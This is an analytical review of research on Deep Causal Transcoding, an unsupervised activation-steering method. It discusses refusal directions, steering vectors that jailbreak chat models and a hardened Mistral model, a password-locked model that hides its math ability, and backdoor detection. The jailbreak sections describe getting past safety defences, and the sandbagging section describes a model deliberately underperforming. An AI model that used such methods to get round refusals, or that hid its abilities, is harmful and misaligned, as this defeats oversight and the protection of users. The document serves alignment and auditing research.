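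The same inequality complicates comparison with the original method. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, only two of 32 vectors (about 6%) made Qwen-14B-Chat comply in a real-world setting, compared with 47% here. But those vectors had to be exactly orthogonal, and at most two orthogonal vectors can each have a cosine of 0.6 with the same direction. DCT's final directions can overlap, which could account for much of the increase. Mack also changed the model, the chat format and how $R$ was chosen, and judged success by a score instead of by reading the answers. He used eight prompts instead of one, which matters because refusal is the obvious thing that eight harmful requests have in common. Mack later said that with ten or more prompts the method tends to find many vectors for whatever concept is most salient in the data.

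### Are they copies of one direction?

If the 240 vectors were one "harmless" direction plus noise, averaging them should remove the noise and give a better vector. Mack tried the average and the top singular vector, which is the direction that best fits all 240 and doesn't depend on their signs. He tested each by adding it to the residual stream at the usual length and by directional ablation, which stops the model from writing along that direction. He then ablated the output directions too.

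| Test | Individual vectors, mean | Individual vectors, best | Average vector | Top singular vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add input directions | 7.85 | 14.19 | 9.80 | 10.31 |
| Ablate input directions | −2.39 | 5.94 | 7.30 | 6.78 |
| Ablate output directions | −3.91 | 1.73 | 2.55 | 2.90 |

When added, the average vector scores higher than the typical individual vector but well below the best one. Mack concludes that, taking the score at face value, the vectors are not just noisy copies of one direction. In the model above with $c=0.6$, the average of 240 copies would have a cosine of 0.996 with $d$. Its component along $d$ would be about two-thirds larger than any single copy's, so it should easily outscore them all.

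The 14.19 appears to be the highest test score among the 240 vectors, which means Mack picked the best vector on the same instructions he used to score it. This inflates the best vector's score, but probably not enough to matter. Luck alone would produce a gap of 4.4 points only if a vector's score varied from one instruction to the next with a standard deviation of around 15 logits. It is harder to explain why the best vector scores 14.19 here when the winners in the main experiment averaged about 8. Perhaps this run was unusually good, or perhaps Mack computed the two figures differently.

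The single-direction view could also still be right if the average vector pushes too far along $d$. The view predicts that the average will win only if a harder push always raises the score, and steering usually stops working well beyond some length. Testing the average at several lengths would settle this, but Mack reports only one. He instead proposes replacing a group of similar directions with their average and measuring how much worse the DCT fits the model's second derivatives. A much worse fit would mean that the differences between the directions are real.

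### One primary direction, many secondary ones

Mack's finding seemed to conflict with an influential result from earlier in 2024. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues calculated a direction as the difference between a chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this one direction from the activations at every layer and token position largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They did this for a range of chat models and described the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

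Mack's ablation results suggest a way to reconcile the two. Ablating a typical DCT vector gave a score below zero, while ablating the average vector gave 7.30, higher than ablating even the best individual vector. If Mack chose that best vector on the test set, the choice favored it over the average, so this comparison is more reliable than the one for addition. The table has no score for the unsteered model, so we can't tell whether ablating a typical vector helped at all.

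Mack proposes that the model has one *primary* harmfulness direction, which it relies on for ordinary harmful requests, and many *secondary* directions, which it doesn't normally need but which can override refusal when added. Removing the primary direction would disable refusal, as it did for Arditi and colleagues, while removing a secondary one would have little effect.

The ablation results support a shared primary direction, $d$, but are much weaker evidence for secondary directions, because noisy copies of $d$ would produce the same results. Ablating a vector that has a cosine of 0.6 with $d$ still leaves 64% of the model's activity along $d$, while ablating the average removes about 99% of it. Addition tolerates noise better, since a vector only has to push far enough along $d$ and the noise mostly fades in later layers. The case for secondary directions therefore depends on the addition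 test and its one surprisingly strong vector. Comparing Mack's average vector with the direction that the method of Arditi and colleagues gives for the same model would be a useful further check.

The number of refusal directions matters for safety training. Some defences train a model to scramble its internal activations on harmful content while leaving them unchanged on acceptable content. Mack suspects that such training settles on the easiest solution, which is to suppress only the direction that best separates the two kinds of content. If so, an attacker could still use any secondary directions. This is partly why Mack later tested a hardened Mistral model. He calls the evidence for multiple directions suggestive, but thinks the possible consequences are serious enough to plan for.

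### The output directions

In Mack's picture of refusal, the output direction means "refuse". If the output directions had captured this, ablating them should have worked well, but the typical score was −3.91 and the best aggregate reached only 2.90. Mack suggests that the output directions may represent side effects of the decision to refuse instead of the decision itself. He correctly notes that this doesn't contradict the shallow-circuit principle, but it leaves little support for the claim that distinguishes that principle from the April one, that the change at the target layer is also meaningful.

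A commenter predicted that the output directions would show much less multiplicity than the input directions. Mack had expected the same but found mixed evidence. Training with orthogonal output directions was unstable, which fits the prediction. But the top output directions in this DCT were less similar to one another than the input directions were, and had a lower condition number.

That second measurement may be misleading. OGI, as posted, computes the output directions while the input directions are still orthogonal, then updates the input directions. The final output directions are therefore the effects of a more varied set of vectors than the 240 Mack tested. This could also partly explain why ablating the output directions did so little. The direct test would be to add each of the 240 vectors and compare the changes at layer 20, as Mack did for two vectors in April.

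The commenter also wondered whether output directions simply make certain words more or less likely. Mack guessed that at layer 20 they do something more abstract, but had no hard evidence.

### Later work on refusal

Research since 2024 has moved away from the view that a single direction controls refusal, though not necessarily towards hundreds of independent directions. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that refusal depends on multi-dimensional "concept cones". Each cone contains every positive mixture of a few basic directions, so it includes infinitely many directions that can control refusal. On this account, the number of working vectors a search finds depends mostly on how long it runs, and the cone's dimension is more meaningful. Mack's 240 independent vectors can't all lie exactly inside a cone of low dimension,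 but they could lie near one.

Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether to refuse it, at different token positions. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Mack calls his vectors "harmless" directions, but his jailbreak score doesn't distinguish between these two effects. A vector that blocked only the refusal and left the judgement of harm intact would score just as high.

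In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues also found two dimensions behind refusal, using an unsupervised analysis of Llama-3.1-8B. They interpret these as harmfulness and topic. But they fixed the number at two in advance, so the result isn't evidence about how many there are.

The closest parallel to Mack's experiment is in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, by Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026). They computed separate directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including refusing to help with crimes, declining to give professional advice and saying that a question is incomplete. In Gemma-2-9B, typical cosine similarities between these directions were 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly orthogonal. Yet adding almost any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. At the reported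 strength, Gemma refused over 90% of both harmful and harmless requests whichever direction the researchers used, which left little room for the directions' effects to differ.

Ablation again gave different results. The researchers took the harmful requests that each model normally refuses and counted how many it stopped refusing after ablation.

| Direction ablated | Qwen-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B |
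|---|---|---|---|
| Single-category directions (range) | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0–14.1% |
| Direction from all categories pooled | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

This is the same pattern as Mack's, found with labelled data and in three model families. Many different directions work when added, but ablation works best with a direction that combines them. (The paper also reports that ablating the main safety direction made refusals of safety-related requests collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the low single-category figures.) Joad and colleagues attribute the pattern to a core of features shared by all kinds of refusal, plus a long tail of features specific to particular styles and subjects. The directions differed mainly in *how* they made the model refuse, with some producing moral judgements and others short expressions of confusion. If Mack's vectors work in a similar way, the slight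 differences between their answers would suggest feature splitting around a common core, and a defence that removed the core might counter most of the vectors at once.

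## Two altered models, and later use by others

The refusal experiments used an ordinary chat model. Mack also tried the exponential DCT on two models that other researchers had altered, one to hide its mathematical ability and one to resist harmful requests. He wanted to see whether the settings from the refusal experiments would also work on them. They worked unchanged on the mathematics model, but not on the model altered to resist harmful requests.

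### A model that hides its mathematics

Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) built password-locked models to study sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. They trained one version of DeepSeek-Math-7B to imitate the answers of the much weaker Pythia-1B unless the prompt contains a password. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, this model gets 65% right with the password and 3% without it. Knowing both figures makes it easy to measure how much of the hidden ability a method recovers.

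If a shallow circuit controls the lock, an early signal that the password is missing causes a later layer to suppress the model's ability. A vector that cancelled this signal would unlock the model without the password.

Mack trained a DCT on eight MATH questions, chose the vector with the best accuracy on a validation set of 32, and tested it on 100. As *Deep Causal Transcoding* reports, accuracy rose from 3% to 23%. The share of the lost performance that this recovers is

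$$\frac{23-3}{65-3}=\frac{20}{62}\approx 32\%$$

With only 100 test questions, the 95% confidence interval for the 23% runs from about 16% to 32%. If we treat the 3% and 65% as exact, the recovered share is between 21% and 47%. The improvement is real, but its size is quite uncertain.

Choosing the vector adds another kind of noise. Suppose all 512 vectors were useless and each had a 3% chance of solving any given question. If their results were independent, the highest-scoring one would probably solve at least five of the 32 validation questions, or 16%. Mack measured the 23% on a separate test set, so this effect doesn't inflate it. But 32 questions are too few to rank 512 vectors reliably, and the DCT may well have contained a better vector than the one he picked.

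Picking the vector required correct answers, so the procedure as a whole isn't label-free. A tester who suspects a model of hiding mathematical ability has plenty of questions with known answers, but picking a vector would be harder for an ability that is dangerous or difficult to grade. Picking also takes a lot of computation. Trying 512 vectors on 32 questions means generating 16,384 solutions, whereas training the vectors can take under a minute. Mack later said that training had become so efficient that generating text was the bottleneck.

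Supervised methods recover more. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often restored a locked ability completely, and that reinforcement learning often worked when they could only grade answers. Reinforcement learning is the closer comparison because Mack's selection step also used graded answers.

Steering has one advantage over both. After fine-tuning, a tester may wonder whether the training restored an ability or taught it. Mack derived the vectors from questions without answers, and choosing one of 512 vectors conveys at most 9 bits of information about the answers. That is far too little to teach a model competition mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability.

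But a jump in accuracy wouldn't prove that a model was sandbagging. One of the April vectors had greatly improved the arithmetic of an ordinary base model that nobody had locked. Mack also reports no comparison with random vectors or better prompts on the locked model. A tester who found a similar jump could conclude that the original score understated the model's ability, but would need other evidence to know why.

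### A model hardened against harmful requests

Mack suspected that activation-scrambling defences, such as the representation rerouting developed by Zou and colleagues (2024), leave some harmfulness directions usable. A model hardened this way answers harmful requests with gibberish. Mack tested the defence on a version of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2.

In this test, the attacker can edit the model's activations, which ordinary users can't. The argument for testing this easier attack is that a defence that fails against it may also fail against a determined attacker who controls only the prompt. Sklar and colleagues (2024) had already given some reason to doubt the defence by breaking a rerouted Llama-3-8B, pushing its activations towards those of a copy fine-tuned to be toxic.

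Mack had to change two defaults, the source layer and the scale $R$. After trying several source layers, he chose a different one, where steering with a vector trained on the bomb-making prompt produced coherent text, but about a "bomb" that was an ice-cream dessert. He then trained on eight harmful instructions at this layer, and the calibration rule gave an $R$ too small to bring out anything meaningful. He quadrupled it by hand for steering, and the top-ranked vector then had a success rate of 62%.

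Mack compares this with the 6.2% that Zou and colleagues reported for another attack on the model's activations. The gap is too large to be chance on a test set of any reasonable size, but a fair comparison would run both attacks on the same requests with the same grader. Mack's instructions came from AdvBench, while Zou and colleagues used requests from HarmBench. Mack graded the answers with HarmBench's Mistral-7B classifier, and he doesn't say whether the earlier figure came from the same classifier.

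The sample answers also suggest that some of the compliance was only partial. In one, the model says it can't help and then gives a generic outline. In the other, a guide to escaping the police includes advice to pull over when it is safe. Even so, the defence was meant to make the model incoherent on such requests, and with the vector it responded fluently.

The result less clearly supports feature multiplicity. Mack scored only the top vector, so we don't know how many directions survived the defence. A single direction could also explain the attack's success. If the vector stops the model from recognising a request as harmful, the scrambling may never start, and the attack wouldn't need an extra direction that the defence had missed. Comparing the vector with the harmfulness direction in the model before hardening would help distinguish these explanations.

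The fourfold correction is a serious problem. For small pushes, the error in the calibration rule grows roughly as $R^4$, so a fourfold increase in $R$ makes the error about $4^4=256$ times larger. If that growth held over the whole range, the rule would have needed $\lambda=128$ instead of 0.5 to produce the scale that worked. Mack had the impression that Mistral-7B was more sensitive to $R$ than Qwen-1.5-7B, which may partly explain the correction. The defence may also contribute, because random pushes could easily disturb activations that are already scrambled, and the error would then reach its threshold at a small $R$.

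Mack could correct the scale because he knew which behaviour he wanted and saw that it was missing. An auditor searching for an unknown behaviour wouldn't have that feedback, so on this model the calibration rule didn't solve the April method's problem with hand-chosen settings.

### Tests that the follow-up left out

*Deep Causal Transcoding* lists backdoor detection as an application and proposes a circuit for it, but Mack reports no experiment with planted backdoors. The backdoored models from April would have been a natural comparison, because so few of the original method's vectors brought out the planted behaviours. A DCT might find more such vectors, or find them with less compute.

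The subtle arithmetic backdoor that the original method missed would have been a harder and more useful test than the locked mathematics model. The locked model performs badly on nearly every question, so a vector only has to restore normal performance. An auditor of the backdoored model would see normal performance, and the vector would have to bring out a rare error. DCT still favours directions with large downstream effects, but training 512 vectors at once gives it a better chance of finding weaker ones.

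Anomaly detection, which compares a running model's activations with stored vectors, also remained untested. Mack had agreed in a comment that follow-up work should try to show that the method works, but the December post again lists it only as a goal.

However, a vector that steers a model well might not detect a backdoor trigger well, because it can bring out a behaviour without lying along the direction that the real trigger activates. If many directions produce the same behaviour, as Mack suspects for harmfulness, a trigger could activate one that the auditor hasn't stored. Steering experiments can't show how well the vectors detect triggers, so someone would have to run a backdoored model on prompts with and without the trigger, and count the missed triggers and false alarms.

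Readers and Mack himself suggested further uses:

- **Recovering a trigger.** Mack proposed searching for text whose activations resemble a vector that brings out the bad behaviour. He thought this might be easier than searching for text that directly produces the bad output, and planned to start with supervised vectors because the problem is so hard.
- **Honest confession.** A commenter on the December post wanted a "truth-serum" vector for models that deny having done something wrong. The training objective would reward a large effect when the model had something to confess and penalise an effect when it didn't, to avoid false confessions.

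The confession proposal would need pairs of situations in which the experimenter knows what the model did. Using these pairs would make the search more specific but also more dependent on labels.

### A comparison with supervised steering

Mack had put off comparing DCT with supervised steering. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) later made such a comparison in *Beyond Linear Steering*, using DCT as a baseline for their method, K-Steering. K-Steering trains a small neural network to recognise several attributes from a model's activations, then uses the network's gradients to push the activations towards the attributes an experimenter wants. The other baseline was contrastive activation addition (CAA), a standard supervised method that takes the average difference between activations with and without an attribute.

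The researchers built two sets of questions. ToneBank tests conversational tones, such as casual or cautious, and DebateMix tests ten debating styles, such as arguing by analogy or shifting the burden of proof. For DCT, they learned 256 vectors over each model's last five layers. They then tried the vectors on 100 samples and matched each tone or style to the vector that most increased a classifier's probability for it. So this use of DCT also needed labels, but only after the vectors had been learned.

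For all three methods, the researchers used a binary search to find the strongest steering that kept the text coherent, according to GPT-4o-mini. The scores below show how much steering towards one attribute raised its probability, according to a classifier on the model's final layer. A score of 0 means no improvement over the unsteered model.

| Questions and model | CAA | DCT | K-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
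| ToneBank, OLMo-2-7B | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| ToneBank, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| ToneBank, Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| DebateMix, OLMo-2-7B | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| DebateMix, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.56 |

K-Steering did best throughout. DCT's average is higher than CAA's, 0.23 against 0.18, but the gap depends on CAA's near-total failure in the last row. When the researchers steered towards two or three attributes at once, CAA and DCT had almost identical averages, about 0.14 for pairs and 0.04 for triples. This is a respectable result for DCT, since its vectors were not trained to represent tones or debating styles.

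DCT did worse in the paper's other tests. On questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, it scored below CAA for all four attributes: bias (0.04 against 0.36), refusal (0.11 against 0.37), toxicity (0.35 against 0.41) and unhelpfulness (0.31 against 0.49). In a test of steering Llama-3.2-3B *away* from 16 tones and styles, it beat CAA on only one. GPT-4o-mini judged the text in that test, so the final-layer classifier didn't cause the poor result.

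Some of this may be due to how the researchers used DCT. Mack's slices were ten layers deep and started earlier in the model. A five-layer slice at the end filters out less noise and leaves few layers in which a steering vector can change the model's plan. CAA used directional ablation to steer away from an attribute. If the researchers also ablated a single DCT vector for each attribute, a low score would be expected from Mack's refusal results, where ablation worked well only after he averaged many similar vectors.

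The classifier scores also warrant some caution. Oozeer and colleagues checked them by asking GPT-4o-mini whether K-Steering or CAA had produced more of the desired attribute, and its answers matched the classifier's in 10 of 15 cases. They had chosen the cases where the classifier scores differed most, so agreement should have been relatively easy. They didn't include DCT in this check.

The comparison is most useful to someone who already knows which attribute they want, and for them the supervised K-Steering looks like the better choice. The comparison doesn't test whether DCT finds behaviours that nobody had thought to label, which is the reason for using DCT.

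### What the method finds, and who uses it

Mack observed in early 2025 that the method tends to find the most salient concept in its prompts. His examples were refusal and a password-locked model, for which the method finds vectors that raise the model's ability.

This tendency makes the choice of prompts more important than the word "unsupervised" suggests. An auditor doesn't have to name the behaviour, but still needs prompts in which it is prominent. These are fairly easy to choose for sandbagging, because the auditor can use the test on which the model did suspiciously badly, but much harder to choose for a backdoor whose subject is unknown. The low TruthfulQA score for refusal might have a similar cause, since refusal is unlikely to stand out unless the training prompts give the model something to refuse. Oozeer and colleagues don't describe the prompts they used to train the DCT.

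In the same comment, Mack said that eliciting "complex many-token behaviors" was a current priority. DCT measures how a vector changes the activations on a prompt, before the model has written an answer. A change of subject or a decision to comply can show up in those activations. But a plan that unfolds over hundreds of tokens may barely affect them, even if its consequences are large, so the objective could easily miss it.

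Other groups have published little about using DCT. The clearest case is *Beyond Linear Steering*, which uses it only as a baseline. The *Power Steering* project developed the related idea of steering with the Jacobian. There don't seem to be published replications of the main DCT results, or audits that used DCT to look for sandbagging or hidden knowledge. In the comments on *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, one reader called the core idea sound but regretted not having seen MELBO used much in practice. Mack and Turner may have continued the work without posting about it, as researchers often do, and companies rarely publish every tool they use in an audit.

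Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) use a different method of unsupervised steering in *From Directions to Regions*. They divide a model's activations into thousands of regions, each with a centre and a few main directions of variation, and steer by moving an activation part of the way towards a centre. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, this worked better than steering with sparse autoencoder features in most settings, typically with about twice the score for coherence and fit to the intended concept.

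Their method learns from 100 million activations on ordinary text, so the regions are a better guide than DCT to what a model normally represents. Like sparse autoencoders, though, they could miss a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the text. A commenter on the April post had suggested using a similar statistical model to keep steering vectors within the normal range of activations. Combining the regions with DCT could show which DCT behaviours still occur under that restriction and are therefore likely to matter in ordinary use.
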